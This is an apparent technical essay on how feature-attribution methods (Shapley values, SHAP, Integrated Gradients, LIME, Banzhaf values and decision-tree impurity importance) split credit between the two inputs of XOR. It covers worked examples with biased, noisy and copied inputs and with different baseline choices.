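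A model that accepts numbers between 0 and 1 can still produce unequal shares. The function x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2² matches XOR in all four rows, but the method divides its interaction of −2 into −2/3 for x1 and −4/3 for x2. The shares differ only because of how the model behaves at values that never occur in the data.

This also affects how to read the paper's main loan example, in which an applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. Dividing the two features' joint effect on the score equally gives each 0.066, while the new method gives 0.114 to the account and 0.018 to the credit history. The split would have been equal if the calculation had used only the start and end values of both features, so it must have used intermediate values for at least one of them. Whether those values mean anything depends on how the dataset codes the feature.

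Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, also objects to the assumption that inputs contribute equally to an interaction. In the film review "plot is fun but confusing", for example, the word "confusing" can dominate its interactions with the other words. Lu proposes a directional score that starts from how much one input's presence changes the information another provides about the outcome. On XOR, the presence of X2 raises the information X1 provides from 0 bits to 1, and X1 does the same for X2. The score then subtracts an average over interactions with inputs outside the pair, but plain XOR has no such inputs, so the score is the same in both directions.

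### Where the extra information comes from

The argument for symmetry on the plain dataset is that swapping the names X1 and X2 leaves the function and the probabilities of the four rows unchanged. A rule that uses only the function and these probabilities must give the bits equal shares, or its answer would depend on which column was called X1. Dehez accordingly describes weights as a way to cover asymmetries "not included in the underlying game".

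That is a reason to demand evidence for an unequal split, but not to rule one out. Timestamps often show which sensor reading or medical test came first, and invoices show what each measurement cost. Causal order is usually harder to establish. The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates asymmetric Shapley values, but the user has to supply at least a partial causal order. The user can group inputs that should be treated equally. For a related method, causal Shapley values, the user must also say which groups of inputs have hidden common causes (confounding).

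An analyst who is unsure of the order can weight each order by its probability. Someone who is 80% confident that X1 came first would give X1 a share of 0.2 and X2 a share of 0.8, while someone with no idea would give each bit 1/2.

Frye and colleagues advise using causal information only after an expert has verified it, since a wrong causal order cancels the method's benefit. On XOR, reversing the order moves all the credit from one bit to the other. A reader can't detect the mistake from the XOR table alone, because its three columns are interchangeable.

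## When an equal role in the formula does not give equal credit

On plain XOR, the two inputs get equal shares because of the probabilities of the four rows as well as the formula for Y. If the probabilities change but the formula stays the same, the inputs can get unequal shares even under a method that obeys the symmetry axiom.

### What the symmetry axiom compares

Frye and colleagues read the symmetry axiom as requiring equal credit for features that are "identically informative". The axiom applies to inputs with equal gains, whatever their roles in the formula. The gains come from the value function v, which depends on the formula but also on the distribution of the inputs, the other inputs in the data and the performance measure.

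In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show that two inputs can have equal roles in a model's formula but unequal roles in the value function. Their model adds two independent inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. One input is 2 with probability p and the other with probability q. When both are 2, their Shapley values are 1 − p and 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, for example, the shares are 0.1 and 0.5, although the inputs have equal roles in the formula and the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry.

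In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) had already replied to an earlier version of the example. They point out that the axiom does hold for v, which is asymmetric here. They also find the unequal shares sensible, because an input further from its average moves the output further from the output's average.

The dispute is about which function "symmetry" should refer to. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) separates game-theoretic axioms, which concern v, from functional axioms, which concern the model itself. It treats functional axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as requirements for every good method. For scores that average over a distribution of reference inputs, Sundararajan and Najmi note that a symmetric model guarantees equal shares only if the distribution is also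 symmetric in the same inputs.

### A biased coin

Let X1 equal 1 with probability 0.9, and keep X2 as an independent fair coin. Y is still their XOR, and it still equals 1 with probability 0.5.

X1 alone says nothing about Y, because X2 is fair. But X2 alone is now informative. If X2 = 0, Y is 1 with probability 0.9, and if X2 = 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.1. Either way, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so X2 alone provides 0.531 bits. The pair still provides 1 bit. The Shapley values are:

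- X1: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.234
- X2: 1/2 × 0.531 + 1/2 × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.766

X2 gets more credit although only X1 has changed. Someone who doesn't know X1 can now assume it is 1 and will usually be right, so X1 is easier to do without. If X1 were always 1, Y would be the opposite of X2, and X2 would get all the credit. Pries and colleagues prove that their method always gives a constant input a score of zero.

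The same biology could therefore produce different scores in different populations. Suppose a disease occurs in people who have either a gene variant or an exposure, but not both. If 90% of people have the variant and half have the exposure, the exposure gets about three quarters of the credit. If the percentages are swapped, the variant gets that share. The two share the credit equally if both are at 50% or both are at 90%, because the distribution is then symmetric. At 90%, however, each gets only 0.34 bits, because the disease is easier to guess.

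The size of the gap depends on how v measures performance:

| Value function | Value of X2 alone | Share of X1 | Share of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.531 | 0.234 | 0.766 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Berkelmans-Pries dependency | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

All three measures give the pair a value of 1 and X1 alone a value of 0, so they differ only in the value they give X2 alone. Given X2, the expected value of Y is 0.9 or 0.1, which is 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5. The Berkelmans-Pries measure divides this distance by the largest possible distance, 0.5, to get 0.8. Explained variance squares that ratio to get 0.64. Mutual information gives X2 an even lower value.

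X2 gets about three times as much credit as X1 under mutual information and nine times as much under the Berkelmans-Pries measure. On plain XOR, the two inputs get equal credit, and the choice of measure changes only how much each gets. Fryer and colleagues found Shapley values of 0.265 for each input with distance correlation and 0.16 for each with HSIC, another measure of non-linear dependence.

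None of the three measures is wrong. The Berkelmans-Pries figure matches how much X2 helps someone guessing Y, since X2 alone raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, four fifths of the possible improvement. Mutual information suits someone who needs good probabilities. But whether X2 is "nine times as important" as X1 depends partly on the measure used.

The removal score that Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer does give the two inputs equal credit here. It divides the increase in squared error from removing an input by that input's variance. Both figures are 0.09 for X1 and 0.25 for X2, so each input scores 1, as on plain XOR. The division cancels the effect of the bias, and the score then reflects only that flipping either bit always flips Y.

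### Why being necessary is not enough

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, test explanation methods on several versions of XOR with normally distributed inputs whose correlation varies. They set the true importance of each input at 0.5, whatever the correlation, because predicting Y requires both.

Two fair bits still get equal credit when they are correlated. Suppose X1 and X2 are each fair but agree 95% of the time. Y is then 1 in 5% of cases whether X1 is 0 or 1, and the same holds for X2, so neither bit alone gives any information about Y. Both gains are still the same for the two inputs, so their shares are equal. However, the total drops to 0.286 bits because Y has become easy to guess.

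But the reason Ayad and colleagues give is not enough to establish equal shares. With the biased coin, a perfect prediction still requires both inputs, yet X1 and X2 have different Shapley values and different removal scores. Equal shares result from equal gains, and fair bits have equal gains even when they are correlated.

### A noisy recording

Now suppose both coins are fair again, but the instrument recording X1 is wrong 10% of the time. Y depends on the true value of X1, while the data contain only the recorded value.

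Neither recorded input alone gives any information about Y. Together they predict Y correctly 90% of the time and give 0.531 bits of information about it. Each input has a gain of 0 if it comes first and 0.531 if it comes last, so each gets the average, 0.266 bits. The shares are equal even though only X1 was recorded badly.

X2 loses credit because it is useful only in combination with X1. In the earlier example where a third coin, X3, supplies a separate part of the target, the same fault would lower the scores of both XOR inputs but leave X3's score at 1 bit.

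The equal scores are also the only ones the data can justify if the method treats the inputs alike. The table of probabilities would be the same if the errors in 10% of the rows were in X2 or Y instead of X1. An engineer would gain 0.469 bits by repairing the instrument for X1 and nothing by replacing the one for X2. No importance score calculated from these data can show this difference, because the data don't show which instrument is faulty.

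Label noise should also lower the total credit. Ayad and colleagues flip a fraction ε of the labels and set each input's true importance at 0.5 × ε, so importance rises with the noise, from 0.125 when a quarter of the labels are flipped to 0.25 when half are. But with half the labels flipped, Y is independent of the two inputs, even taken together, so there is no credit to divide. For fair bits, the Berkelmans-Pries measure would give each input 0.25 when a quarter of the labels are flipped and 0 when half are.

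### A copied input

If C is an exact copy of the XOR input X1, adding C lowers X1's Shapley value to 1/6 and raises X2's to 2/3. This is because the whole credit goes to whichever input completes the XOR pair in each of the six orders in which the three inputs can arrive.

| Order of arrival | Input that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| X1, C, X2 | X2 |
| C, X1, X2 | X2 |
| X1, X2, C | X2 |
| C, X2, X1 | X2 |
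| X2, X1, C | X1 |
| X2, C, X1 | C |

X2 gets the credit in four of the six orders, and X1 and C each get it in one. Pries and colleagues report the same scores for this dataset.

The symmetry axiom applies to X1 and C, which always have the same gains. It no longer applies to X1 and X2, because once C is present, adding X2 produces the full gain and adding X1 produces none.

The imbalance grows with the number of copies. With m identical columns in total, X2 gets no credit only when it comes first in the ordering, so its share is m/(m + 1). With ten identical columns, X2 gets 10/11 and each identical column gets 1/110.

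An imperfect copy has a smaller effect. If C matches X1 only 90% of the time, and v is mutual information, the scores are about 0.32 for X1, 0.09 for C and 0.59 for X2. Any measurement related to X1, not just an accidental duplicate column, can therefore lower X1's score and raise X2's.

Copying doesn't always lower a group's combined credit. In another dataset used by Pries and colleagues, the inputs are three fair bits and the target is the binary number they form. Each bit scores 1/3. When one bit is copied, the two copies score 0.202 each, or 0.404 together, and the other two bits fall to 0.298 each. The Berkelmans-Pries measure gives each of these bits more credit the earlier it is added, and having two copies makes it more likely that one is added early. An XOR bit gets credit only when it is added after the other bit. Having two copies of X1 makes it more likely that one is added before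 X2, in which case X2 gets the credit.

The Banzhaf value, which averages gains over sets instead of orders, gives X1 and C 1/4 each, so together the copies keep the 1/2 that X1 had before. This follows from 2-efficiency, the property that two inputs' scores sum to the score they would get if merged into one. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* reports that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this property. But X2's score still rises to 3/4, and the scores now sum to 5/4.

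Explaining a particular model may give a different answer from explaining the data. Suppose the model calculates the XOR of X1 and X2 and ignores C. Janzing and colleagues argue that, to drop an input from such a model, one should average over its usual values without using what the remaining inputs reveal about it. They illustrate this with a model that receives two identical bits and outputs one of them. The unused bit gets some credit if the calculation uses the known bit to infer the missing one, and zero otherwise.

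On the copied XOR data, their approach gives C nothing and splits the credit equally between X1 and X2. But it doesn't restore equal shares for the biased coin, because the biased X1 is independent of X2, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two ways of averaging give the same result when the inputs are independent.

### Missing and irrelevant inputs

Pries and colleagues publish exact scores for two more versions of XOR. If the data contain only X1, its score is 0. If they contain X1, X2 and an unrelated third input, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. (Their appendix codes the XOR bits as 1 and 2, for which the printed formula no longer gives XOR. This is probably a misprint, since the main text uses 0 and 1 and the published scores require that coding.)

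The table compares these versions under four scoring rules, using mutual information in bits. Scores appear in the order of the inputs listed.

| Inputs in the data | Input alone | Shapley value | Removal by refitting | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Biased X1, X2 | 0, 0.531 | 0.234, 0.766 | 0.469, 1 | 0.469, 1 |
| Noisy X1, X2 | 0, 0 | 0.266, 0.266 | 0.531, 0.531 | 0.531, 0.531 |
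| X1, copy of X1, X2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X2, irrelevant input | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

All four rules give the irrelevant input no credit, but only with enough data. Pries and colleagues describe five inputs with ten possible values each and a target unrelated to any of them. There are 100,000 combinations of inputs, so in a much smaller sample hardly any combination occurs twice. The five inputs together then appear to determine the target, and each gets 1/5 of the credit.

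Inputs can also get equal shares for the wrong reason. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of every input in a row is unique in the training data, any one input identifies the row, so all the inputs get equal credit for that prediction even if the model doesn't treat them alike. If XOR data used continuous inputs with no repeated values, this calculation would give each input half the credit, but only because each input alone seemed to determine Y. The interaction term would be −1 instead of +1.

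### Which results each side can accept

People who score each input alone can accept every row of the table. With the biased coin, a clinic that can afford only one test should now choose X2, which has the higher score. Copied or missing columns don't change an input's score, because it is calculated without the other columns.

Defenders of removal scores can accept the biased coin too, since removing X1 now hurts performance less than removing X2. The copy is harder for them to accept, because X1 and C both score 0. Those scores are correct for someone deleting one column, but they would mislead someone deleting every column that scores 0.

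Pries and colleagues accept the lower score for a copied input because its information becomes "common knowledge". This explains why X1 falls but not why X2 rises. One possible defense of the rise is that X2 is now harder to replace than X1, which has a copy. That makes sense if importance includes how replaceable an input is, but less so for a scientist asking how X1 and X2 affect a disease, because the disease doesn't depend on how many times someone measured X1.

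The largest gain works better for that scientist, because Catav and colleagues prove that adding or deleting an exact copy of an input never changes the other inputs' largest-gain scores. This result covers only copies, so X1 still scores 0 if nobody recorded X2. The rule also gives unequal scores with the biased coin.

Those who give credit to the pair can report the biased coin as 0 for X1, 0.531 for X2 and 0.469 for the combination. The Shapley values are unequal because X2 has some value alone; the inputs still share their joint term equally. The copy complicates the report. X1 and X2 have an interaction term of 1, as do C and X2, while all three together have a term of −1 because the two pairs provide the same information.

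The biased coin doesn't help advocates of unequal shares. Like the copy, it produces unequal scores without breaking the symmetry axiom.

### Does the score describe the input?

Pries and colleagues warn that adding or removing features can change a feature's score. On XOR, adding X2 to the data raises X1's score from 0 to 1/2, and then adding a copy of X1 lowers it to 1/6, although X1's relationship to Y stays the same. An input's Shapley value therefore depends on which other inputs are in the dataset, so two laboratories studying the same process can correctly report different values if they measured different variables.

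Scoring each input alone avoids this dependence on other columns, but the score still depends on inputs missing from the dataset. Suppose two hospitals record only X2 and Y. At one hospital, the unrecorded X1 is a fair coin, so X2 scores 0. At the other, X1 is 1 in 90% of patients, so X2 scores 0.531. The scores differ even though X2 has the same distribution and the same role in the formula at both hospitals.

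The adjusted removal score of Verdinelli and Wasserman comes closer to describing the formula, since it is 1 for each input whether the coin is fair or biased. But it gives X1 credit only if X2 is in the data, and it is undefined when the data include a copy of X1. Removing X1 then doesn't make predictions worse, and the other inputs predict X1 perfectly, so the score is 0 divided by 0.

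## Whether equal shares hold for a single prediction

The scores so far mostly describe a whole dataset. Explaining a single prediction also requires a baseline, which is an input or distribution of inputs used for comparison. The baseline supplies the value of any bit that the calculation treats as missing. On XOR, whether X1 and X2 get equal credit for a prediction depends on the baseline.

### All four cases as the baseline

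SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley formula to single predictions. Its value function is the model's average output given the inputs whose values are known, starting with the overall average when none are known.

Take a perfect XOR model, with the four cases as equally likely baselines. As calculated earlier, the average output stays at 1/2 until both bits are known, so X1's SHAP value is:

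- Output 1: 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4
- Output 0: 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/2 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/4

X2 has the same two gains, so it gets the same score in every row.

| X1 | X2 | Output | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

X1's score also depends on X2. When X1 = 1, its score is +1/4 if X2 = 0 and −1/4 if X2 = 1. Enouen and Liu treat each input's SHAP value as a function of the whole row, and on XOR the functions for X1 and X2 are identical. A plot of X1's scores against its values would show no trend, because the same two levels, +1/4 and −1/4, would appear at both X1 = 0 and X1 = 1.

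### Combining the scores of many predictions

Signed scores cancel out when averaged over the dataset, so people usually average their absolute values, which gives each input 1/4. *CIMLA* (2023) instead takes the square root of the average squared score. It justifies this with linear models, where the result equals the absolute value of an input's coefficient if the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1. On XOR both methods give 1/4, because every score has the same absolute value.

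Fryer and colleagues trained a classifier on XOR data with XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, and reported a SHAP score of 3.19 for each input. Signed scores would average about zero, so these are presumably averages of absolute values. They probably exceed 1/4 because XGBoost classifiers normally add log-odds instead of probabilities. Adding two scores of 3.19 to log-odds of 0 would give 6.38, which corresponds to a probability of 0.998.

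Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, questions whether averages of this kind measure importance, since each SHAP value measures an input's influence on one output. A model that always gives the opposite of XOR is wrong in every row, yet both inputs still have an average absolute SHAP value of 1/4. The inputs strongly influence this model's output without helping it predict Y.

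Frye and colleagues avoid both problems by explaining the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They keep the signs when they average the scores, and the averages sum to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have without the inputs. Accuracy here means the chance that an answer drawn from the model's predicted probabilities is right. Each input scores +1/4 in every row for the perfect XOR model, so nothing cancels, and −1/4 for the model that is always wrong.

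### One case as the baseline

Now let the baseline be the single case (0, 0), so that any missing bit is 0. To explain the row (1, 1), the calculation needs four outputs:

- Neither bit present: XOR(0, 0) = 0
- Only X1 present: XOR(1, 0) = 1
- Only X2 present: XOR(0, 1) = 1
- Both present: XOR(1, 1) = 0

If X1 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, a change of 1. If it comes second, it lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, which is 0. The same is true of X2, so the scores are (0, 0). They sum to zero, as they must when the output equals the baseline output. Flipping either bit would still change the output, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a bit has no effect.

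For the row (1, 0), X1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second. X2 is 0 in both the row and the baseline, so adding it changes nothing. The scores are therefore (1, 0), with all the credit going to X1.

These unequal shares do not break the symmetry axiom, because the two bits have different gains. Sundararajan and Najmi's version of symmetry for models requires equal shares when the model treats two inputs alike and the inputs have equal values in the row and equal values in the baseline. The inputs have different values in the row (1, 0), so this version doesn't require equal shares either.

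The same pattern holds whichever of the four cases is the baseline. If the row differs from the baseline in one bit, that bit gets the whole change in output, which is 1 or −1. If it differs in both bits or neither, both scores are 0. So no single case from the table can, as a baseline, give the two inputs equal shares of a nonzero total. For AND, a single baseline can. Sarpong and Commey explain the output of x1 × x2 at (1, 1), where a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input 1/2 and a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to x2.

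### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also explains a prediction relative to a baseline, but it needs a model that accepts values between 0 and 1. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the row. For each input, it averages the model's rate of change with respect to that input along the line, then multiplies the average by the input's total change.

The simplest smooth function that matches XOR at all four cases is f = x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2. Its rate of change is 1 − 2 × x2 with respect to x1, and 1 − 2 × x1 with respect to x2. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal t along the path, so:

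- Score of x1: ∫ (1 − 2t) dt from 0 to 1 = 1 − 1 = 0
- Score of x2: ∫ (1 − 2t) dt from 0 to 1 = 1 − 1 = 0

Raising either input increases the output in the first half of the path and decreases it in the second half, and the two effects cancel. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), x2 stays at 0, so it scores 0. This also keeps the rate of change for x1 at 1, so x1 scores 1. The Shapley value gave the same scores with this baseline.

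Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value agree here because f is multilinear, meaning that no input is raised to a power. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) notes that this agreement was already known for multilinear functions, and extends it to sums of products where each product applies the same function to every input it contains. Both methods therefore still give (0, 0) for the row (1, 1) if the last term of f is replaced with −2 × x1² × x2².

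For the earlier example x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2², the single-baseline Shapley values are still (0, 0), but Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x1 and −1/3 to x2 because it also depends on the model's output at inputs between the four cases.

### Averaging over the baselines

The equal quarters return if we explain the row (1, 0) against each of the four cases in turn and average the scores.

| Baseline | Baseline output | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
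|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For the row (1, 1), one baseline gives X1 a score of −1, another gives X2 a score of −1, and the other two give both inputs zero, so each input averages −1/4. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that Shapley values are always the average of the single-baseline values when the calculation fills in missing inputs from a distribution of baselines without adjusting for the known ones. The XOR bits are independent, so by Sundararajan and Najmi's result for independent inputs, these values equal the SHAP values that do adjust for the known inputs.

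Because of the averaging, in an XOR row with output 1, X1's score is the probability of drawing the baseline that differs from the row only in X1, and X2's score is the probability of drawing the one that differs only in X2. In a row with output 0, the scores are these probabilities with a minus sign. The shares are equal exactly when those two baselines are equally likely.

With the biased coin from the previous section, where X1 = 1 in 90% of rows and X2 is fair, they are not:

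| Row | Output | Share of the data | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 45% | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5% | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

X2 gets nine times as much credit as X1 in most rows, but the ratio reverses when X1 has its rare value, so a dataset-level score favouring X2 would be wrong for one prediction in ten. The dataset-level scores now also depend on the type of average. Averaging absolute values gives 0.09 for X1 and 0.41 for X2, while *CIMLA*'s root-mean-square gives 0.15 and 0.43. X1's score increases more because squaring gives more weight to its few large values.

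Averaging over baselines can also hide effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of day had the largest score, ignoring sign, in more than 60% of the single-baseline comparisons, but its average score was only 3 because its positive and negative scores mostly cancelled. Scores can't cancel this way within one prediction of the perfect XOR model, because no baseline output is above 1 or below 0. They cancel only when signed scores from different rows are averaged.

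### Linear surrogates

Another way to explain a prediction is to approximate the model with a linear function and report its coefficients. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this using altered copies of the row being explained. If we fit a linear function to the four XOR cases, weighting them equally, it predicts 1/2 in every case, like the additive model described earlier, so both inputs have a slope of zero.

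*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives a slope of zero to inputs the model doesn't use. That is desirable, but an evenly weighted fit to XOR also gives a slope of zero to both inputs, which the model does use.

*Explaining by Removing* and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) both prove that a linear fit over all sets of inputs, with equal weight on each set, gives the Banzhaf values. An input's Banzhaf value is its average gain over all sets of the other inputs. In the raw XOR table, changing X1 from 0 to 1 gives a gain of 1 when X2 = 0 and −1 when X2 = 1, so the average is zero. These are the same gains that cancelled when we explained (1, 1) against (0, 0).

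The zero slopes depend on the outputs the surrogate is fitted to, as well as on its linear form. Suppose we explain the row (1, 0) and fit the surrogate to the average outputs SHAP uses instead. These are 1/2 with neither bit known, 1/2 with only one known, and 1 with both known. An evenly weighted fit gives each input a slope of 1/4, which is its SHAP value.

Giving more weight to cases near the row also produces nonzero slopes. Suppose we explain (1, 1) and multiply a case's weight by 4 for each bit that matches. The weights are 16 for (1, 1), 4 for each case that differs in one bit, and 1 for (0, 0). The weighted average output is 0.2 when X1 = 1 and 0.8 when X1 = 0, so each input has a slope of −0.6. The slopes are equal because the two neighbouring cases have equal weight. The more weight we give to nearby cases, the closer each slope gets to −1, which is the effect of changing one bit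 from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1.

### The objection from products

XOR becomes multiplication if we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 in both the inputs and the output. For example, the inputs (1, 0) become (−1, +1), and their product is −1, which stands for an output of 1.

Kumar and colleagues use products of this kind to argue against equal splits. A missing input averages zero, so the value function stays at zero until every input is known, and the inputs share the output equally whatever their sizes. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 1/2. Raising the first input by 1 would increase the product to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 would increase it to 11. Someone looking for the most effective change could not see this difference from the equal scores.

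This is a strong objection for continuous inputs, but the equal scores on XOR don't hide any such difference, because flipping either input reverses the output.

A defender can also reply that the equal split depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), inputs of 10 and 0.1 have Shapley values of 4.95 and −4.95. The signs now differ because the first input raises the product and the second lowers it.

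Kumar and colleagues' objection to averaging gains applies here. In the row (1, 0), each input has a SHAP value of 1/4, but changing the bits never moves the output by 1/4.

A default baseline of zeros is also a problem because the credit it gives depends on how the bits are coded. When the bits are coded 0 and 1, a baseline of zeros is one of the four cases, and both inputs get zero credit for the row (1, 1). With the −1 and +1 coding, zero is halfway between the two values of a bit. The same row has a coded output of 1, and each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi list invariance to such changes of units as a desirable property. Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value both have it, but only if the analyst converts the baseline along with the inputs. The midpoint corresponds to (1/2, 1/2) in the original coding. With that baseline and the function x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 ×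 x2, each input again gets 1/4 or −1/4. These equal shares depend on the model's output at a point that never occurs in the data.

### What the baseline should represent

Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. They point out that the average may not be an outcome anyone would expect. For example, XOR's average output is 1/2, but it only outputs 0 or 1.

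Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison deliberately, because people usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a loan application. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00 when they compared the application with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they compared it with accepted applications only.

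The same approach changes the scores on XOR. To explain why (1, 0) gives 1 rather than 0, we can use only the two cases with output 0 as baselines. The baseline (0, 0) differs from (1, 0) only in X1, so X1 gets all the credit, and (1, 1) differs only in X2, so X2 gets it all. Each input therefore averages 1/2. The shares are still equal, but they now sum to 1, the full difference between the two possible outputs.

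Unequal shares can be just as appropriate. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant should use a baseline that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those inputs then get no credit. In the earlier two-valve example, an operator who can reach only the first valve should use a baseline in which the second valve is unchanged. The first valve then gets all the credit for a failure.

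When the bits are biased, the analyst must also choose whether to compare a case with typical cases or with all possible ones. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting. In their data, 90% of applicants are men and half are good lifters. For a man who is a good lifter, using baselines drawn from the data gives a credit of 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Treating all four combinations as equally likely gives 0.375 to each. The equal credits better show that the model requires both traits, while the unequal credits show what sets this applicant apart from the others.

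Equally likely baselines would also restore the equal quarters for the biased XOR coin. But with more complicated inputs, they can produce irrelevant comparisons. Merrick and Taly found that using such baselines in a model of income assigned almost all the credit to capital gains, although more than 90% of people in the data had none.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), which applies Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP to geoscience, likewise treats different baselines as answering different questions. For plain XOR, there is no reason to prefer one row as the baseline, so averaging over all four is reasonable and leads to equal shares. That changes if 0 has a meaning of its own. Suppose the bits record whether a patient takes each of two drugs, and either drug alone causes a side effect but the two together do not. For a patient taking both, a baseline of no drugs gives each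 drug a score of 0, which is correct if the question is whether the treatment as a whole caused the side effect. A doctor thinking of stopping only the first drug needs a baseline in which the patient still takes the second. The first drug then scores −1, because stopping it would cause the side effect.

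## Why a decision tree credits one input and not the other

The usual importance score for a decision tree depends on how an algorithm built the tree, not just on what the tree predicts. A tree can predict all four XOR cases correctly and still give one input a score of 1 and the other 0.

### How a greedy tree picks its splits

A decision tree is a series of tests on single inputs, such as whether X1 is 1. Each test splits a group of rows (a "node") into two smaller groups, and each final group gets one prediction. CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the standard algorithm for building these trees, is greedy, meaning that at each node it tries the available splits, keeps the one that gives the largest immediate improvement, and never revises it.

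A split helps if it lowers impurity, a measure of how mixed the outputs in a group are. If a share p of the rows has Y = 1, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. The decrease from a split is the original group's impurity minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two new groups. An input's impurity importance is the sum of the decreases from all the splits on that input, with each decrease weighted by the share of all rows that reach the split.

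Suppose a tree for XOR splits on X1 first. Both halves still contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the impurity stays the same. Splitting each half on X2 then separates the outputs completely.

| Step | Impurity before | Impurity after | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split all rows on X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Split both halves on X2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the tree splits on X1 first, X1 scores 0 and X2 scores 0.5, or 0 and 1 after rescaling to sum to 1. A tree that started with X2 would give all the credit to X1. Before rescaling, each score is the gain from adding that input in a single order, so the scores match the asymmetric Shapley values for that order.

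With real data, sampling noise decides which input comes first. In 10,000 rows of XOR data, the share of rows with Y = 1 typically differs by about 0.01 between X1 = 0 and X1 = 1. With that difference, splitting on X1 lowers the Gini impurity by about 0.00005, one ten-thousandth of the total. X2 has its own chance difference. CART splits first on the input with the larger difference, and that input ends up with almost no credit. In a new sample, the order has an even chance of reversing.

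Some tree-building programs also do not split a node if the best decrease in impurity is below a threshold. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review, warns that this rule needs care because a seemingly weak split may make powerful ones possible further down. On XOR, even a very low threshold can stop the tree before its first split, so the tree predicts 1/2 for every row and both inputs score 0. CART evaluates only one split ahead, although *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), Gilles Louppe's doctoral thesis, notes that a good impurity measure should ideally account for possible improvements deeper in the tree.

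### The same pattern in XGBoost and in a product

Fryer and colleagues found this pattern in an XGBoost classifier trained on 10,000 rows of XOR data, which reached perfect accuracy on separate validation data. XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its built-in importance score, "gain", measures how much an input improves the branches where it appears. The gain was about 0 for one input and about 1 for the other, and either input could get the higher score.

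Using many trees did not make the scores more equal, probably because the trees all learn from the same rows, so the same chance imbalance keeps putting the same input first.

The effect also occurs outside XOR. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analysed a model whose output is proportional to the product of its inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the output is 4α × x1 × x2 plus noise, where α sets the scale. For a numerical output, impurity is the variance. The two inputs are interchangeable, so an ideal tree with unlimited data could split on either one first.

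If the tree splits on x1 first, that split lowers the variance by 4α²/16, and splitting both halves on x2 lowers it by another 5α²/16. Starting with x2 produces the same four groups but swaps the scores, so x1's importance differs by α²/16 between the two trees. That is about 8% of the variance to be explained, whereas on XOR the choice of first input determines which input gets all the credit. The gap is smaller here because each input also has a large effect on its own.

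These results contradict the common assumption that the inputs near the top of a tree matter most. Scornet points out that counting how often an input appears in the first levels is an inaccurate measure of importance when inputs interact. On XOR, this count would favour the input whose impurity importance is 0.

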